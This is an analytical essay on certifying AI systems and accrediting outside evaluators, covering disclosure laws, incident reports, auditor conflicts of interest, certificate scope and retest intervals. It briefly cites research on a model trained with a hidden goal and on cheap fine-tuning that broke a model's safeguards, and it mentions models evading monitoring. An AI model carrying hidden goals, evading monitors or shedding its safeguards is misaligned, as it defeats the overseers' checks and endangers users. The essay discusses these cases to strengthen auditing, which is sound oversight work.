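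Training computation could be handled in the same way. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists it among the subjects companies disclose least about, along with training data and how people use the models after release. Without the figure, outsiders can't check whether a developer has classified its model correctly under a computation threshold. A certifier who has seen the records could confirm that a model's training used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations without publishing the exact number.

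### Labels and templates

NTIA's *Recommendations* (2024) call for a standard set of basic disclosures, such as model cards or "nutritional labels". NTIA expected a common format to reduce costs for everyone who evaluates AI systems, and thought the government might help shape it, as it did for food labels. Food labels are easy to compare because they all list the same quantities in the same units. AI safety has few such quantities, so AI labels could look just as precise while reporting results from different tests.

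Section 123 of the Great American AI Act draft would have NIST run a pilot programme to create a documentation template. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the template's fields would include the model's name, developer, release date, training data cutoff, languages and terms of service. An evaluator could use these fields unchanged, but they mostly identify the product and do not show whether the model is dangerous. The draft also calls for "objective performance metrics", which could be more useful if NIST included tests of hazards and safeguards.

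STREAM is closer to what an evaluator needs. Its 28 criteria include reporting how many questions a test had, who graded the answers, which safeguards were switched on and how well human experts did. Reed and colleagues applied it to reports on three models from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in their summary, and none met the other seven. None included an example question, full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or specific conditions that would prove the report's conclusions wrong. The EU's Model Report should include something close to all three, though only the AI Office is sure to see them.

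Leaving human scores out of a disclosure can change how a result looks. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison is rough. Readers of the original report could see steady improvement but not how the model compared with experts.

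### How complete and accurate the disclosures are

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the main public measure of developers' disclosure, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. The 2025 index used different indicators and added companies, so the size of the real change is unknown.

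Disclosure seems to depend more on the company than on the type of product. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored 26 model cards, the documents that describe a model for its users, on 20 aspects of how developers source training material for models that write code. Scores were high for a few aspects, such as licensing and acknowledging sources. They varied mainly between model families, and specialist coding models differed little overall from general ones. A mandatory template could reduce the variation between families.

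Developers also change their safety frameworks without clearly saying so. Zhu compared consecutive versions of frameworks from seven developers. Where developers had published their own accounts of the changes, those accounts omitted or only vaguely mentioned 64% of the important ones. This share was 70% for changes that weakened a commitment and 52% for those that strengthened one. The accounts omitted 30% of the important changes entirely.

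For example, Google DeepMind once defined one threshold as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. It later removed the "2x" and the dates, though its announcement said it had "sharpened" the capability levels. An evaluator would struggle to fail any developer under the new wording, because it no longer gives a figure or baseline period to test against.

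These percentages are approximate. Language models did much of the coding under Zhu's direction, no second person coded the changes independently, and the coders often disagreed about whether an announcement was clear or only partial. The study also doesn't show that companies meant to hide anything. But developers can easily fix the basic problem by publishing a marked-up copy of each new version. Anthropic did this for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest.

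SB 53, RAISE and the EU Code all require some explanation when a framework changes, but none requires a list of every changed commitment, which Zhu recommends. Until the law requires such a list, certifiers should compare the versions themselves and state on the certificate which version they used. Otherwise they will accept any unannounced weakening as the new standard.

There is much less evidence on accuracy, because these studies compare documents with checklists or with each other. They can find missing information, but can't show how much of the disclosed information is true. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have a reason to disclose selectively, and discusses "safetywashing", in which developers publish figures that make a system look safe without making it safer. A certification scheme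 could produce better evidence by publishing how often evaluators find developers' statements to be wrong.

### Incident reports as a trigger for new checks

An incident can show that the tests behind a certificate missed something. Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to break into a company's network. The EU Code requires the developer to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days for a death. The developer's final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, must include the inputs that caused the failure and any safeguards the attacker got around.

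An evaluator could use that report to repeat the attack on the certified version and try variations. If the attack works reliably, the failure rate used to set the grade is too low, and the evaluator should retest the safeguard. If it works only on a version with different tools, the certificate may still be accurate for the version it covers.

American incident reports would help less. The California and New York laws require the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. They also define incidents narrowly. Neither law would require a report of the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, unless the theft led to death or injury. Someone with the weights can often remove the safeguards on which the model's grade was based. The EU Code explicitly counts the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach.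 It also lists near misses, which could have caused serious harm but didn't, among the reasons to update a Model Report.

Incident reports are confidential under both state laws, so a certifier may never learn of them. A certification scheme should require developers to send the certifier a copy. Schwab argues in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that a critical incident should automatically trigger an outside assessment within a set period. A full audit after every report would give developers a reason to call incidents minor, so the scheme could start with a short review of the report. It could reserve larger penalties for incidents that developers hide.

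### Whether disclosure is enough

A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to ensure safety and accountability. There is a reasonable case for this approach. Large developers must publish and follow their safety frameworks, and the bill prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Researchers, journalists and competitors can look for contradictions, and employees can report what outsiders can't see. The state does not have to choose a test before scientists agree on one, or wait until there are enough qualified auditors.

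Earlier drafts of SB 53 and RAISE also required annual independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement. *AI Audits*, a policy memo on the changes, acknowledges that the weaker versions are easier to implement and pose less risk to trade secrets, but objects that regulators lose the chance to verify a developer's claims before harm occurs. Both laws ban false statements, but the ban deters lying only if someone is likely to discover the lie, and both excuse false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

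Schwab adds that punishing developers for breaking their own frameworks rewards those that promise little. xAI's promise of "regular" reviews would be hard to break, whereas a company that promised a review every six months could be fined for a late one. The standards body therefore has to set minimum commitments, and the evaluator has to judge both whether the framework is adequate and whether the developer followed it.

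Disclosure also has to change what people do. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research finding that most people do not find the many mandatory disclosures understandable or useful. Business customers can test some claims themselves, such as whether a chatbot answers accurately about their own documents, but they can't test whether a developer's unreleased model evades its monitoring. They also shouldn't test safeguards by experimenting with biological weapons. Someone with access has to check those claims. Brundage and colleagues describe such checks as the alternative to companies "grading their own homework".

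The shortage of auditors better supports phasing in checks than relying on disclosure permanently. NTIA acknowledged in 2024 that requiring audits of every high-risk system might not yet be feasible, but it expected requirements to help the auditing profession develop faster.

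## Accrediting outside evaluators and keeping them independent

A rule that requires outside checks creates work for bad evaluators as well as good ones. Six AI companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have each agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company promised only to hire an external auditor, so it could choose a firm that has never tested a language model.

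### What an accreditor examines

Suppose a small firm wants accreditation to test whether chatbots will help someone make a biological weapon. Assessors from a body such as UKAS would look at five things:

| Subject | What the assessors do | A reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Interview the testers and watch them run a test | Nobody on the team can tell whether an answer about pathogens is correct |
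| Impartiality | Read the firm's contracts and ask about staff shareholdings | The firm earns a bonus if the chatbot passes |
| Methods | Have two testers score the same answers separately | Their scores differ widely |
| Complaints | Follow past complaints from arrival to decision | The tester who made a disputed decision also ruled on the complaint |
| Repeat checks | Come back at set intervals | The two biologists have left and the firm hasn't replaced them |

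If the firm passes but its work later gets worse, the accreditor can suspend or withdraw its approval.

ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors, requires them to reassess each body they accredit at least every five years and to examine a sample of its work at least every two. Those intervals are reasonable for a laboratory that tests kettles, but an AI evaluator's methods can go out of date within months, so an AI scheme would need at least yearly visits.

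Accredited laboratories usually also take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends identical samples to several laboratories and compares their results. A similar test is possible for AI evaluators. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams found the goal, but the fourth, which could only prompt the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

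An accreditor could plant faults in models and see which evaluators find them. It would need to plant many, because an evaluator that finds eight out of ten could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Even so, this test would be a better measure of an evaluator's competence than a list of its staff's degrees.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires and leaves open

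Bodies that certify management systems follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. Since July 2025, those that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001 have had an additional standard, ISO/IEC 42006. Accreditors can use it to assess certifiers' staff and procedures (ISO, 2025, introduction).

The final draft, prepared in January (ISO, 2025), bars a certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. The certifier also may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections". It may teach a public course if the material is generic and available to anyone.

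These rules deal with one conflict of interest but not the bigger one that arises because the developer chooses and pays the certifier. ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises this payment as a potential threat to impartiality, but certifiers have to manage the threat themselves.

The draft also requires a certifier's auditors to know about AI techniques, the relevant law and the client's line of business, but it lets the certifier set the competence criteria and decide how deep that knowledge has to go. One certifier might require five years' experience of building language models, while another might accept a short course. An accreditor could object to the short course, but would have no fixed minimum to cite.

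The draft's method for calculating audit time is another weak point for frontier developers. It starts from the number of people involved in the AI life cycle and then adjusts for other factors, which made sense when people wrote the code. According to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield's *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. If a developer replaced half its engineers with AI agents, the starting figure for audit time would fall, even though the auditor might have more to check.

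ISO/IEC 42006 applies to certifiers of management systems, not to teams that try to get past a chatbot's safeguards. ISO/IEC 17025 covers test laboratories and ISO/IEC 17065 covers product certifiers, but both are general standards for any kind of product. Someone still has to write the AI-specific additions that accreditors would need to recognize a competent jailbreak test.

### How few AI audits cite a standard

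Researchers who write about AI audits rarely connect them to any standard. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents about audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, or how the system fits its surroundings. Fewer than 5% (at most two documents) referred to an established standard or certification. Nearly 75% used an internal approach, and over half did not specify an auditor's role.

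These figures describe a particular literature, not the whole audit market. About two thirds of the documents proposed an audit method without applying an existing one. Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases in November 2024, before ISO/IEC 42006 existed. Commercial practice is probably more standardised. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates that cover model development as well as products.

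### Who would approve the evaluators

Several groups have proposed arrangements more specific to AI than ordinary accreditation. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit American listed companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out a more gradual approach. Evaluators have also written a voluntary standard for themselves, AEF-1.

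| Design | Who approves evaluators | Who pays them | Who can withdraw approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | A national accreditor | The client | The accreditor |
| Oversight board | The board, under standards that government approves | Undecided | The board |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | AI companies, through an opt-in fee | Presumably the clearinghouse |
| UK roadmap | Nobody yet | Mostly the client | Nobody yet |
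| AEF-1 | Nobody; evaluators declare that they comply | Charities and AI companies | Nobody |

Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Its inspectors review finished audits to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. In 2023 they found at least one serious deficiency in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. They deliberately pick many audits that look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but 46% is still high for a profession with exams, licences and a century of practice.

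The AI version would accredit auditors, inspect their work, revoke credentials, and fine offenders or refer them for enforcement. Brundage and colleagues suggest it could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. To make capture harder, they would bring in board members from outside the AI and audit industries and let several governments appoint and remove those members.

This is the most complete of the designs, but it needs legislation. Copying the PCAOB also would not settle who pays, because listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The board is politically vulnerable too. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have folded the PCAOB into the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the provision did not survive in the Senate.

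The clearinghouse would take the choice of auditor away from the developer. The Federation of American Scientists prefers to have a federal body oversee private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would itself be under direct government oversight, so a president who wanted to favour one developer could still pressure it.

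The opt-in fee is a bigger problem. A developer that expects a bad audit has good reason to stay out, and any developer that joins gives up the right to pick a friendly auditor. Without pressure to join, the clearinghouse would mostly audit the companies that least need it. Government customers could create that pressure by buying only from members.

Britain has not chosen an accreditor for AI assurance firms. Under the roadmap published by the Starmer government, which ended in 2026, a consortium would begin with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills an assurance professional needs. These could later support professional certification. This order is sensible because an accreditor can't examine people against a standard that doesn't exist, but it leaves buyers with no one to complain to in the meantime. The government also promised an £11 million innovation fund.

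AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, RAND, SecureBio and five other organisations set up in December 2025. Evaluators who follow it disclose conflicts of interest, do not let their payment depend on the result, and keep control of their methods. Bodkin and colleagues point out that it covers access to AI systems, data and documentation but does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. The standard is useful as contract language, but an evaluator that broke it would lose only some reputation.

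European proposals give accreditation to a regulator. The think tank interface would have the EU's AI Office accredit evaluators, with public money to help the market grow. The office would then both rely on evaluators' reports and decide who may write them. This is convenient and gives the office a strong interest in quality, but an evaluator that disagreed with the office might worry about its accreditation.

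### What happened when auditors stopped working for the polluter

The best evidence on auditors' conflicts of interest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, much as AI developers do now. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of a different system, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

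The trial covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made these changes:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, which they called back-checks.
4. In the second year, they also paid auditors partly for accuracy.

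The old system was close to worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, but back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, a pattern consistent with falsification.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. The drop in pollution is the more important result because it shows that honest reports can change what companies do, at least where a regulator reads them and can punish violators.

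Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period and reported more honestly under the new one. The regulator had already approved every auditor in the trial. So a stricter entry exam would probably have done little to fix the problem, which was not mainly a lack of qualified auditors.

The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants got the first three together. Random assignment without back-checks might do much less. A government that adopted only the cheapest part of the package could not assume it would get the same result.

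### Ratings that the issuer pays for

Credit ratings are a longer-running example. A rating agency grades the chance that a borrower will repay its bonds. Until about 1970, the agencies sold their ratings to investors. Moody's then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used the gap between those dates to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's, but only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as those expected to bring higher fees.

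The worst results came decades later, in mortgage securities. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. How the agencies were paid was only part of the reason. Their models also badly underestimated a nationwide fall in house prices, a mistake that an agency paid by investors could have made too.

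Two other findings matter for AI. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) found that top-rated mortgage securities from large issuers lost more value than similar ones from small issuers, which it attributed to the agencies being more generous to their biggest customers. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that the quality of the two older agencies' ratings fell as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share.

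The second finding gives reason to doubt that more auditors will mean better audits. Brundage and colleagues have good reasons for wanting a large and diverse pool of auditors, including new methods and less reliance on any one firm. But if developers choose from that pool, they can pick the most lenient auditor. The rules for paying and assigning auditors therefore need to be in place before the market grows much. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to payment by the audited company.

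### What carries over to a market with few clients

Gujarat had hundreds of plants. Frontier AI has a handful of developers, and some of the usual protections stop working at that scale.

One way to keep evaluators independent is to limit how much they can earn from a single client. In other fields the limit is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If an evaluator worked only for the six companies in the White House agreement, and each paid the same, each would supply 16.7% of its income, which is over the higher limit. A specialist would need either other work, such as testing hiring tools, or a looser limit. Brundage and colleagues consider a higher limit possible but do not propose a number.

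Random back-checks have a similar problem. If inspectors repeat one audit in five, an auditor who falsifies five reports has a 67% chance of getting caught at least once, but one who falsifies a single report, for its one large client, has only a 20% chance. With six developers and one audit each per year, an oversight board can afford to recheck every audit and should do so.

Random assignment requires several qualified auditors. If only two firms can test for biological risks, a developer has an even chance of getting either one and is already familiar with both. Random assignment could also send an auditor who knows one developer's trade secrets to that developer's closest rival. A neutral body could still assign auditors by drawing at random from the firms with no recent ties to the developer.

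Back-checks are harder for AI audits than for pollution audits in Gujarat, where an inspector could put a probe in the same chimney the auditor had tested. An AI auditor's conclusion may rest on weeks of interviews and on a judgement about what a model might do under pressure, so two honest teams could disagree. An inspector can still check the factual parts, such as whether the auditor ran the tests it listed and reported every failure.

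Central payment carries over best because its cost hardly depends on the number of clients. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million or more, so six a year would cost $6 million or more. An industry levy could easily raise that. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a similar fund, run by an independent non-profit, with written criteria for who qualifies as an assessor.

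Insurers could also pay the auditors. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it wants an accurate audit more than a flattering one. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues call insurers natural principals for auditors. The argument holds for ordinary losses, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's files. It is weaker for a catastrophe, because the insurer's loss is capped by the policy limit or its own bankruptcy.

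### Finding enough qualified people

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

Those numbers aren't comparable with the British government's count of 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024. That market includes software tools, advice and companies' checks on their own systems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology notes that third-party firms make up a fairly small part of it. Few of those firms could test whether a frontier model would help someone work with a pathogen.

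The shortage makes independence harder to enforce, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them and own shares in those companies. Excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest barring lead auditors from holding direct shares in the company they audit, while letting other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. They also suggest letting a recent employee work as a subcontractor on one technical question.

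Disclosure is a weak safeguard against conflicts of interest. A specialist with $2 million in a developer's shares has a strong reason to overlook a fault, and disclosing the shares in an appendix doesn't change that. It would be better to keep such people away from any question that could affect the grade, even if the audit took longer.

Accreditation could help train evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification with separate endorsements for fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Unaccredited researchers could do limited technical work under an accredited lead, and graduate students could earn money and experience that way. In *Ecosystem Requirements*, the US government's NTIA had already called for more investment in training students in fields such as applied statistics.

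Long audits also make independence harder to maintain, because auditors get to know the people they are checking. Bodkin and colleagues, who report that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to embedding outside auditors, recommend rotating them and excluding anyone who had a meaningful role in the work under review. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. That depends partly on what happens after a critical report, since an embedded auditor whom the company can dismiss at will is hardly more independent than an employee.

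### Access and liability

A developer can influence an outside evaluator by controlling its access to models, even without paying it. Evaluators need early access, and they usually get it through confidential contracts negotiated one at a time. An evaluator that publishes a harsh finding may worry about losing access to the next model. An accreditor could require standard contract terms so that a developer could not offer better access to a more lenient evaluator.

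Auditors can protect a developer's legitimate secrets by working on the company's premises or on its monitored laptops. In one test, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure hardware that kept each side's material hidden from the other, though only with small systems not in commercial use. When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors can.

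Researchers without a contract have less protection. In March 2024, over 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, a promise that companies would not punish good-faith safety testing. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* explains that people who look for flaws in ordinary software already have some of this protection, through company policies and the Justice Department. Someone who tests a chatbot's safeguards may be breaking its terms of use and could lose their account.

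Accredited auditors face a different legal risk. Suppose a firm with 40 staff certifies a model, and criminals then use it to cause $5 billion of damage. Victims might sue the auditor, which could not pay that much. A developer might also sue over an unfavorable report that cut its share price. A careful firm might therefore turn down the most dangerous systems, which most need checking.

The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to have insurance, or an equivalent arrangement, in proportion to their clients' annual revenue. A small evaluator whose client earns tens of billions of dollars might be unable to afford or find such a policy. An AI testing scheme that copied this rule could exclude small specialist evaluators and leave the work to large accounting firms.

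Brundage and colleagues prefer limited legal protection for auditors who follow accepted practice, but warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable. The protection should cover honest mistakes, but a firm that reports tests it never ran should lose it. The developer should remain liable in either case, since it built the model and decided to release it.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. It gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Accrediting the auditors would not have fixed that law, because even an honest and competent auditor can assess only what it has been asked to assess.

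### Who profits from accreditation

Many of the people calling for accreditation would make money from it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes about a "giant loophole" in the White House agreement and asks who audits the AI auditors. The article discloses that her company sells accredited AI assurance. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor from another such firm, A-LIGN, argues that a credible market also protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

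The standards and accreditation bodies have interests too. BSI publishes the British edition of ISO/IEC 42006 and runs a certification business. UKAS charges the organisations it accredits, and it formed a consortium on AI quality with the TIC Council, the trade association for testing, inspection and certification companies. IAF, the international forum for accreditors, has since joined the consortium. Brundage and colleagues include staff of AVERI, METR, Apollo Research and the certification company UL Solutions.

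They may still be right. Undercutting was a problem in Gujarat, where some auditors charged less than a proper set of measurements would have cost. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, which is hard to dispute.

Established firms' interest in the accreditation rules matters most in the details, because they gain from rules that reward what they already have, such as insurance, paperwork and a long client list. A small group of biologists or hackers may have none of these and still be better at finding dangerous abilities in AI systems. Accreditors should therefore give most weight to tests in which evaluators look for planted faults, open those tests to evaluators of any size, and publish how many faults each evaluator found.

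## Issuing, renewing and withdrawing a certificate

An evaluator's findings describe a system as it was during the tests. Buyers and regulators will rely on the certificate for months or years afterwards, so the certifier has to decide what it covers, when it expires and what cancels it early.

### From application to appeal

Suppose a shop wants a certificate for a customer-service agent that runs on a large AI developer's model, answers questions and gives refunds of up to $200. The shop and the certifier first agree the scope, which includes the model version, the agent's tools, the languages and the hazards to test. Desai warns that customers might mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement. For example, if the evaluator tested the agent only in English, a badge on the shop's French website would mislead people even if the certificate was accurate.

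After the tests, the certifier can refuse the certificate, grant it or grant it with conditions. For example, the certifier might require a person to approve refunds above $50 until the shop fixes a weakness. The certifier should publish any conditions so that customers and business partners can report a shop that ignores them.

The certifier then monitors the agent. AI CERTs, a company that sells professional AI certificates, describes a UL scheme in which certificates last three years, with yearly visits. UL can suspend a certificate without notice after a product change or a failure to meet the rules, and a manufacturer that loses its certificate must remove the mark. AACI's *Changes that affect the certificate* has similar rules for healthcare organisations. Clients report changes, AACI decides whether to audit again, and it audits new processes before widening the certificate's scope.

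A shop that has to report changes to its AI agent has a reason to call them minor. An AI certifier can check these reports by posing as a customer and sending the live agent test questions at random times.

Suspension gives a client time to fix a problem, while withdrawal ends the certificate. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management-system certifiers, a suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the client hasn't fixed the problem by then, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. Six months is reasonable for missing paperwork but far too long for a model that has started helping people with weapons. The certifier should also record the suspension on a public register the same day, or buyers will keep relying on the certificate.

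Under the same standard, the person who hears an appeal must not have done the audit or made the decision being appealed. For severe hazards, the suspension should stay in force during the appeal, but the ruling should have a short deadline because the developer may be losing sales every day.

### What the certificate covers after a change

A certifier can identify a model exactly with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if even one weight changes. But the behavior of the shop's agent also depends on its instructions, filters and tools, and on how long it may work on each problem, so the certificate should list all of these.

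| Change | What the old tests still show | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The developer replaces the model with a new version | Very little about the new model | Everything |
| A customer fine-tunes the model on its own data | How the original model behaved | Safeguards, and dangerous abilities if the data is specialised |
| The agent gets a new tool | How the model answers in text | How it uses the tool, including under attack |
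| Someone edits the instructions or filters | What the underlying model can do | Refusals, and answers to harmless requests |
| The agent may work longer on each problem | How it did within the old limit | Dangerous abilities |

A certificate for a model should not extend to fine-tuned copies. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, broke its safeguards. Harmless training data also weakened them, though less. A developer could instead seek a certificate for its fine-tuning service, which would have to screen customers' data and test the resulting models.

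A new tool can make the same failure rate more harmful. Suppose the shop's agent misstates the refund policy in 1% of its 10,000 conversations a month. If the agent can only send messages, staff can correct those 100 mistakes before any refund is paid. If it gets a tool that pays refunds, and the average mistaken refund is $80, the same errors cost $8,000 a month. A powerful enough tool could also move the system into a higher risk category.

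Repeating every test after every change would be too expensive for a system that changes weekly. The US Food and Drug Administration sensibly lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI describe planned changes in advance, along with the tests each must pass, and then make those changes without a new application. An AI certifier could approve similar plans, but it should compare each update with the version the evaluator originally tested. If 20 updates in a row each raised the rate of unsafe answers by 5% over the previous version, each might look minor, but the final rate would be 2.7 times the original.

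### How fast a certificate ages

A certificate can stop being useful even if the system it covers never changes, because other models keep improving. METR measures this improvement with a model's 50% time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that the time horizon of frontier models now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over *t* months.

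In January, before the latest estimate, a researcher who worked on the measure put the long-run trend at one doubling every six to seven months (METR, 2026). The slower column below uses 6.5 months.

| Length of certificate | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 1 year | 10-fold | 3.6-fold |
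| 3 years | 1,000-fold | 46-fold |

Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours among public models. At the faster pace, models a year later would have horizons of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Horizons would double ten times over a three-year certificate, the usual length for management systems. Probably no one could write a useful test that far ahead.

The growth rate is more certain than any one model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the 3.6-month doubling time were wrong by 10%, yearly growth would still be between eightfold and thirteenfold. But a systematic error in the human times could make an individual model's horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

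The calculation that models become ten times as capable in a year applies to newer models, since the certified model's weights stay the same. Attackers can use those newer models to find weaknesses in an older system's safeguards, and the developer may have moved its customers to an uncertified successor. An old hiring tool that ranks CVs is less exposed to either problem. Its certificate is more likely to become outdated because the applicants or the jobs have changed.

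A tenfold longer horizon also doesn't mean ten times the risk. METR fits a curve in which a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model's 80% horizon is one fifth of its 50% horizon, *h*. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then roughly

1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^0.86)

On a 40-hour task, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds 12% of the time, one with a 40-hour horizon 50%, and one with a 400-hour horizon 88%. Each tenfold increase in the horizon adds 38 percentage points in this example, but the first makes success about four times as likely and the second less than twice as likely.

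Multiplying an AI system's time horizon by the same factor may not reflect the same gain in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours.

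METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the figures are more relevant to cyberattacks than to biological weapons. In METR's follow-up work, horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. Real work is also messier than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with companies' internal data at an 80% success rate. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

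Risk can also rise faster than the horizon. A model that completes nine of the ten steps in a cyberattack may be of little use to a criminal who can't do the tenth. A modest improvement could then make the attack possible for many people at once.

The 3.6-month figure is a good reason to retest frontier systems several times a year, but it doesn't measure how much more dangerous they have become. A certifier should set the retest date by risk category, with a short interval for a model that could help with cyberattacks and a longer one for an unchanged hiring tool.

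### AIUC-1 and quarterly retests

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched AIUC-1, a commercial certificate for AI agents, in 2025. The certificate lasts 12 months, but according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, the agent must pass technical testing at least every three months to keep it. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, so certificates issued in different months may have different requirements.

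Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), from the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, says the process usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in a company's policies and safeguards and helps fix them. It then attacks the agent to see whether it invents facts, leaks data or misuses its tools. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* says there are over 5,000 test scenarios. Finally, an auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

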